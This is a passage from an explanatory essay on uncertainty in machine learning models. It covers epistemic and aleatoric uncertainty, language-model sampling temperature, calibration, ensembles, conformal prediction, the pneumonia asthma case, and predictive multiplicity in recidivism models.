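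*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports stronger support for the distinction. In its experiments, epistemic uncertainty followed the model's errors, while aleatoric uncertainty followed real ambiguity in the inputs. The researchers built the model to calculate the two separately, so the results are evidence that a suitable design can keep them apart, but not that the usual methods do.

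Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think two terms are too few for the quantities that researchers want to discuss. They would start from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong, and define uncertainty as the loss that person expects from the best available action. If the loss is the squared error of a prediction, this is the variance. If it is the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, this is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. People with different losses can therefore have good reasons to use different measures.

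Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use a related idea to explain why the measures disagree. Under the variance formula, the three models that predict 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same epistemic uncertainty, 0.0067, as three others that predict 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The entropy version gives about 0.031 bits for the first set and 0.019 for the second, although the predictions are equally far apart. Critics have treated this difference as a fault in the entropy version. Alamri and colleagues attribute it to the logarithmic loss, under which equal steps in probability count for more near 0 and 1. For example, going from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the odds, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises them by half.

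They also mention a 2026 paper by Sale and others that defends the distinction as meaningful and blames its problems on the mathematical frameworks now in use. Even Kirchhof and colleagues think the two terms are still worth using, for instance to decide which new training data to collect, if authors define them exactly. The distinction probably can't support more than this. It helps a bank ask whether data on more loans would improve its estimates, but there is no single correct pair of numbers for answering that question.

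These disagreements have almost nothing to do with opacity. The most troublesome examples involve a coin, a straight line, or a single unknown probability, which are models simple enough for anyone to understand.

### Uncertainty in language models

The distinction is harder to apply to language models. A company usually deploys a single set of weights, and with only one candidate model, Var(p) is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the standard split would then count all of the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the cause is missing knowledge.

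Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without saying in which country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because nothing can remove it given only the question, but it also looks epistemic because the chatbot can ask which country the user means. They cite an earlier study that found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches.

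Some papers use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in ways that would seem strange to a statistician. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) includes instructions for labelling a model's wrong answers "epistemic" if they sound confident and "aleatoric" if they sound hesitant. An answer that mentions not having enough information goes in the aleatoric group, though "epistemic" normally refers to uncertainty caused by a lack of information.

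*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty into ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words, instead of using the older division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. These categories are easier to act on because a chatbot can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question or look up a missing fact.

### Measuring uncertainty without reading the model

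An analyst can measure much of a model's uncertainty from its predictions and the actual outcomes, without looking inside the model. Three common methods are calibration checks, ensembles and conformal prediction, which all work on both the bank's formula and a large network.

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 17% happen about 17% of the time. To check this, the bank could take 1,000 past applicants who were not in the training data and whose predicted risk of default was close to 17%, and count how many defaulted. If the model is calibrated, the count should be about 170, and random variation would usually leave it between about 147 and 193. A count of 180 would therefore be consistent with calibration, but 250 would suggest that the model underestimates the risk for these applicants.

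A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of all borrowers default, a model that gives every applicant a 10% risk of default is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between applicants. Like overall accuracy, calibration can also hide large errors for particular groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are renters, who default at a rate of 29%, and half are owners, who default at a rate of 5%. The overall rate is 17%, so a prediction of 17% for every applicant would be calibrated overall but 12 percentage points too low for renters and 12 too high for owners.

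An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The spread of their predictions is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. The bank could also estimate the standard error of its 0.8 this way, by refitting the formula to many random samples of its old loans.

Sale and colleagues trained five neural networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. A randomly chosen digit had higher epistemic uncertainty than a randomly chosen item of clothing 88% to 90% of the time, depending on the measure. They also trained an ensemble on scans of cancer patients and healthy people. For one patient with several tumours, its uncertainty was low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A doctor could use this to decide which kinds of scan to label next, without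 knowing what any weight in the networks does.

The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. Young shows that, under some kinds of training, their disagreement falls to zero while the real epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In another case, where the models fit their training data exactly, the variance of their predictions depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale would quadruple the variance without changing what is known about the world. A large spread is still a useful warning sign, but a small one is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

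Split conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the bank has a network that predicts how much a customer will spend next month, and it wants a range that will contain the true figure 90% of the time. The steps are:

1. Set aside 99 customers who played no part in training.
2. Compare the network's prediction for each of them with what they actually spent, and write down the size of the error.
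3. Put the 99 errors in order and take the 90th smallest. Say it is €120.
4. For a new customer, report the network's prediction plus or minus €120.

This works because the new customer's error, still unknown, brings the total to 100 errors. If she comes from the same population as the other 99 customers, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains her true spending if her error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of at least 90/100. For other numbers of customers, the rule is to add one to the number, multiply by 0.9 and round up. The argument requires no assumption about the network, so it holds even if the network's predictions are very bad, though the 90th smallest error might then be €2,000, which would make the range useless.

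The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of 99 customers. With any particular set, the true success rate will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee is also an average over new customers, so the ranges could be right for only 45% of a group that makes up a tenth of customers and for 95% of the rest. It no longer holds if the population changes, for example because prices rise sharply after the bank has measured the 99 errors.

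Conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A range of €120 either way could reflect irregular spending habits, a shortage of data or a poor model.

### Four combinations

If uncertainty marked out the black boxes, readable models would be certain and opaque ones uncertain. It is easy to find examples of all four combinations:

| | Uncertain answer | Certain or nearly certain answer |
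|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A model of a coin toss that always gives heads a probability of 50% | A tax table that lists the tax due on each income |
| **Opaque** | A large network that predicts whether a patient will relapse | A large network that reads clean printed digits |

A coin-toss model has one parameter and is fully readable, but it cannot predict the next toss. A tax table is just as simple, but it leaves no doubt about the amount due.

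The relapse network's predictions could be uncertain for every reason discussed so far. Patients with the same records have different outcomes, there may be few records to learn from, and treatments change. The digit network may have as many weights and be just as hard to read, but its task is much easier. A clean printed 7 is almost never anything else, and anyone can test the network on thousands of them to confirm that it classifies them reliably. The same network can be much less reliable on smudged pages, even though it is no harder to understand.

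A model's opacity can therefore change without affecting its uncertainty, and vice versa. When researchers worked out how small networks do modular addition, the networks became much easier to understand, but their accuracy did not change. If the bank collects data on four times as many loans, its estimates become more precise, but the formula stays equally readable.

### Why "nearly all" models

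*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes most machine learning as inherently probabilistic, even when a model gives a single answer with no probability attached. Fixed formulas are an exception. The rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has no sampling uncertainty because it was not estimated from a sample, and a new sample could not change it. A tax table has no sampling uncertainty either, because the law sets its figures.

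Some learned models come close to this. An emulator is a model trained to imitate another program, usually because the original is slow. If its output matches the original's for every possible input, there is no uncertainty about what the original would output. The small networks that do modular addition can meet this standard, because a computer can check every sum. Most emulators cannot, because they have too many possible inputs to check. If an engineer tests 300 random inputs and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. An emulator trained on a few hundred runs of a climate simulation has to estimate the results between those runs, so it has sampling uncertainty like any other learned model.

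A model with no sampling uncertainty can still be wrong. If a bank manager had made up the 0.8 without looking at any loans, it would have no standard error, but the bank would have even less reason to trust it. An exact emulator of a bad climate simulation reproduces the simulation's mistakes. The tax table gives the exact tax due on a given income, but someone who gets their income wrong will still pay the wrong amount.

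Language models add randomness that people easily mistake for uncertainty about the world. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, users will get the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

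The company can change this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, Canberra's share becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program nearly always picks Canberra. A lower temperature makes the answers more consistent but adds no information about Australia to the model. If the model had given Sydney the 70%, a low temperature would have made the answer wrong almost every time.

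A model's answers can vary even when it isn't uncertain about any fact, as when it names a different fruit each time someone asks for one. Consistent answers can also be wrong. A model that always predicts "heads" for the next toss of a fair coin is wrong half the time.

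## How opacity and uncertainty affect each other

Opacity and uncertainty are different, but opacity can hide reasons to doubt a model. Someone who reads the model may find a problem that no standard error or interval takes into account. If nobody can read it, nobody may notice the problem. The standard example comes from a medical project in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The score, called AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

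A less accurate system learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of other patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to stay.

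The researchers decided that the neural networks, which had presumably also learned that asthma lowered the risk, were too risky to use on patients. They could have fixed that problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they didn't know what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

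A 95% interval around the model's risk estimate would not have exposed the error. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the records include 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, nearly all treated in intensive care, and that 50 of them died. The estimated risk is 5%, with an interval from about 3.6% to 6.4%. New asthmatic patients at the same hospitals get the same care, so about 5% of them die. The model is accurate and well calibrated on these patients, and adding records from 10,000 more would only narrow the interval around 5%.

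But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know the risk without intensive care. If that risk is 25%, the interval is badly wrong for her question, even though it is correct for the one the data can answer. In Young's terms, this is uncertainty that only data from somewhere else can reduce. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, does call the original model correct for actuarial use, since a health insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

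The case supports the objection, because people found the problem by reading a model. But the rule looked suspicious only because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. They could have missed a misleading rule that matched their expectations.

People can sometimes find this kind of error in a black box, too. The researchers could have entered the same patient into a neural network with and without asthma and compared the predicted risks. But they would have had to think of asthma first, whereas a list of rules shows patterns that nobody thought to ask about. The test might also fail if someone had deleted the asthma variable to be safe. Caruana told Communications of the ACM that a model can still learn the same error from other variables correlated with asthma, so it is better to keep a suspicious variable while studying how the model uses it.

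In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, which people can view on a graph, along with a few terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, slightly better than a random forest at 0.846, so in this case the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

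The 1990s project also had readable models, but nobody recognized those two patterns at the time. Readability gives people a chance to notice a problem, but they may still miss it. The apartment-price formula, for example, made people worse at spotting an inflated price.

### Many models that fit equally well

A person who reads one model learns nothing about the other models that fit the same data just as well. Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Suppose a statistician wants to fit a linear regression using five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, in which only one variable appears more than once.

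Other types of model can also differ from one another while being about equally accurate. When Breiman removed a random 2% or 3% of the training data, he could get a very different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three inputs, starting from different random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

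For Breiman, this was another reason not to read a simple model as a description of nature. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) draws the implication that statisticians who read models this way would not be able to determine which one generated the data. If the bank's formula predicted defaults equally well with total debt in place of missed payments, the 0.8 would be weak evidence that missed payments matter in themselves.

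D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a related problem its common name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if its data and its measure of success don't determine which of many different models it will produce. The bank might train two networks that differ only in their random starting weights and find that both correctly predict the outcomes of about 90% of the old loans it held back for testing. One may depend heavily on income and the other on savings. The test wouldn't reveal this difference, but the networks' accuracy could diverge in a recession that wiped out people's savings but not their salaries.

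Equally good models can also make different predictions for the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure this in two ways. They start with the most accurate model and consider every other model of the same type whose error is at most a set amount higher, such as one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single one of these models replaced the original.

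One of their examples has the same structure as Søgaard's coloured blocks, which no linear formula can sort correctly. Suppose there are 25 blocks of each of the four kinds (red or blue, cylinder or box). For each kind, there is a linear formula that gets that kind wrong and the other three right, which gives four formulas with 75% accuracy each. Any two disagree about 50 blocks, so the discrepancy is 50%. No block gets the same answer from all four, so the ambiguity is 100%.

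Two models that answer yes or no can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it. The share of cases they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which for the blocks is 25% + 25% = 50%. This limit is lower for more accurate models.

Models that predict rearrest about equally well can disagree about many people. On the Florida records that ProPublica collected to study COMPAS, the best linear model misclassified 33% of the people in the test set. Marx and colleagues compared it with models whose error was at most one percentage point higher. They found that 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of those models (the ambiguity), and that switching to a single one could change up to 17% of predictions (the discrepancy). Across eight datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

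Ambiguity varied by group. In Florida data on violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which looks at predicted risks instead of yes-or-no answers, gives a different order for rearrest, with 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African-Americans. It also reports that the results vary considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models are equally good.

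More recent work suggests that the disagreement can be milder in practice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison. They used records of past releases to build 78 alternatives. All were short scoring systems with whole-number weights, chosen to be similarly accurate and treat groups similarly. The researchers tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

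Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. If 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people and their errors were spread as evenly as possible, two of them would agree only about 54% of the time. These models mostly made mistakes about the same people, and they disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

Even with a 91% rate of agreement, about 30% of people had at least one model that disagreed with the others. The true figure may be higher, because the search that produced the 78 models did not cover every possible competitor. Marx and colleagues tried a quick search of this general kind, with 1,100 logistic regressions, and found an ambiguity of only 10% on the data where their exact method found 44%. Singh and Castillo also required that no model lower a person's predicted risk for an adverse fact, such as an early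 start to their criminal activity, or raise it for progress in rehabilitation. They think this requirement may partly explain why the models agreed so often.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, following the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. Each score would still come from one model that people can read. In the test, this rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not return to prison, compared with 43.0% for the readable models that the search started from. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0% for the starting models.

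Model multiplicity is a form of epistemic uncertainty, since it concerns which model is right. It also occurs in transparent models. All the models in both recidivism studies were linear, and anyone could have read their weights.

The objection is right, though, that this uncertainty is easier to measure in simple models. For linear models, Marx and colleagues could use an exhaustive search that proves when it has found the best competitor. According to Singh and Castillo, researchers can list every good model when the candidates are small decision trees or sets of rules, but they can only sample neural networks. Even if the sampled networks agree, others may not. A bank with a large network is therefore likely to know less than one with a simple model about how many of its decisions depend on an arbitrary choice of model. This difficulty comes from the number of possible networks, which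 also helps to make them opaque.

Multiplicity weakens the claim that a readable model reveals the true process behind the data, but there is still good reason to read the pneumonia model. The danger was what that particular model would do to patients with asthma, and its weights or rules showed this exactly, even if many other models would have fitted the data. Rudin also considers interpretability useful in its own right.

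### Explanations that could have come out differently

People who are told why a model reached a decision rarely get a margin of error with the reasons, though perhaps they should. Marx and colleagues present two linear models for the Florida data that have the same error rates (32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing) and give almost everyone the same prediction. In the first model, being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points to a person's score, and having at least two prior offences adds 16.4. In the second, these add 10.3 and 19.8 points. Youth counts for about 3% as much as the prior offences in the first model and about half as much in the second. A young defendant who asked how much his age had counted against him could get either answer, depending on which model the court used.

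Each answer is exactly right about its own model. Post-hoc explanations, however, can vary even when the model stays the same. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that researchers should treat these explanations as statistics. An explanation method reduces a complicated function, often together with a population and a particular case, to a few numbers, just as an average reduces thousands of incomes to one number.

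SHAP, for example, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For a linear formula whose inputs are unrelated, the share of each input is:

contribution = parameter × (this person's value − average value)

The bank could compare the applicant who has two missed payments and an income of 40,000 with all its applicants, who average 0.5 missed payments and an income of 50,000. Her missed payments then contribute 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.2 to her log-odds of default, and her income contributes −0.03 × (40 − 50) = 0.3. The missed payments seem to be the main reason for her refusal.

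Now suppose the bank compares her with holders of its premium credit card, who average 1.8 missed payments and an income of 60,000. Her missed payments contribute only 0.16 and her income contributes 0.6, so income seems to be the main reason. The formula, the applicant and her 17% are the same in both cases. The bank has changed only the comparison group, which she would probably never hear about.

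Sampling also adds variation. If the bank estimates the 0.5 from 100 applicants whose missed payments have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.1, which gives the contribution of 1.2 a standard error of 0.08. Uncertainty in the fitted model matters more in this example. If the 0.8 has a standard error of 0.2, as before, that alone gives the contribution a standard error of 0.3 and a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.8.

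If the model and comparison group are fixed and the bank measures the whole group, SHAP gives one exact answer with no sampling error. That answer can still be misleading. If the group's average income were 40,000, her income would contribute zero, even though a higher income would have lowered her risk. Bordt and colleagues list it as a common mistake to conclude from a zero contribution that an input is irrelevant.

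They are mainly concerned with this sort of misinterpretation rather than with sampling error. They say a statistic can be interpreted only if it captures some intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of a computable problem, and all of them turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured the intuitive idea. By contrast, methods for measuring which inputs are "important" to a prediction often give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. A confidence interval around each answer would not show which method, if any, measures what someone wanted to know.

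Bordt and colleagues think more highly of explanations that state what would need to change to get a different prediction. The question is clear, and people don't need any training to understand the answer. They expect most other explanation methods to be useful mainly to experts, much as p-values are. (A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and even scientists often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect.)

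Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of a model only superficially resemble the ones people give for their own behavior, though some researchers would say the two should work the same way and so be useful to anyone. The statistical view seems safer for a bank, because it prompts the bank to ask what a number measures and how much it might vary. Applicants are unlikely to ask this. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no real content as when given genuine ones.

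### Reporting uncertainty as a kind of transparency

If explanations can be this unstable, stating how uncertain a prediction is might sometimes be more useful. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argue that reporting uncertainty is itself a way to make a model transparent. An explanation gives reasons for a model's behavior, but people also need to know whether the model is likely to be wrong or has too little data for the case at hand.

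For example, the bank's formula shows the applicant with a 17% risk of default how each fact about her affected the result. The earlier range of about 8% to 31%, for uncertainty in one parameter, shows her that the bank's data do not settle whether her risk is above or below the 15% cut-off. She could use this to contest the refusal. Marx and colleagues similarly think that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should be able to contest them and have a say in which model to use.

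Bhatt and colleagues use the example of a model that helps doctors diagnose breast cancer. The disease is more common in older patients, so the training data may include few younger ones, and the model may make more mistakes about them. High epistemic uncertainty for younger patients would show the hospital that it needs to collect more data on them, a gap that someone reading the model's weights might never notice.

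The hospital could also have the model pass a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This works only if the estimates are well calibrated. An underconfident model would waste the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one would let through predictions she should have checked. Bhatt and colleagues consider calibration a precondition for this kind of transparency, since badly calibrated estimates give people false information.

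How a model reports its uncertainty also matters. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a model that gives the stage of a patient's cancer with a 95% range. If the range includes early-stage cancer for many healthy patients, doctors may decide the model is too vague and always overrule it. A narrower range covering the middle half of the possibilities might be more useful for that task, although the true answer would fall outside it half the time.

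Companies might hesitate to publish such ranges for fear of losing people's trust. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that giving a range instead of a single number does not generally make people trust scientists less. Very wide ranges may be an exception, as in a study of COVID-19 death forecasts. This evidence is about trust in people who communicate statistics, and people may react differently to a bank's computer.

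Reporting uncertainty helps people decide how far to rely on a prediction, when to ask a human and where more data would help. It doesn't explain why a bank refused a loan applicant or show what she could change. A method called CLUE is designed to identify which inputs make a model uncertain, but its results are also explanations, so people would need to know how reliable they are.

A narrow uncertainty range also doesn't show whether the model is predicting the right thing. In the invented figures for asthma patients, the estimated risk of death is 5% and the range is narrow. A system that referred only uncertain cases to a doctor might have sent these patients home without review.

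Caruana and colleagues drew graphs that show both what their pneumonia model learned and how uncertain it is. They trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data and added error bars to show how much each curve varied. They concluded that an apparent drop in risk after age 100 was probably not real, because the error bars there are wide. Few patients in the data were over 95.

The heart rate curve had a different problem. The model barely distinguished between rates of 40 and 120. This looked odd to people who knew what a normal heart rate was, so the researchers checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records apparently listed all normal rates as zero.
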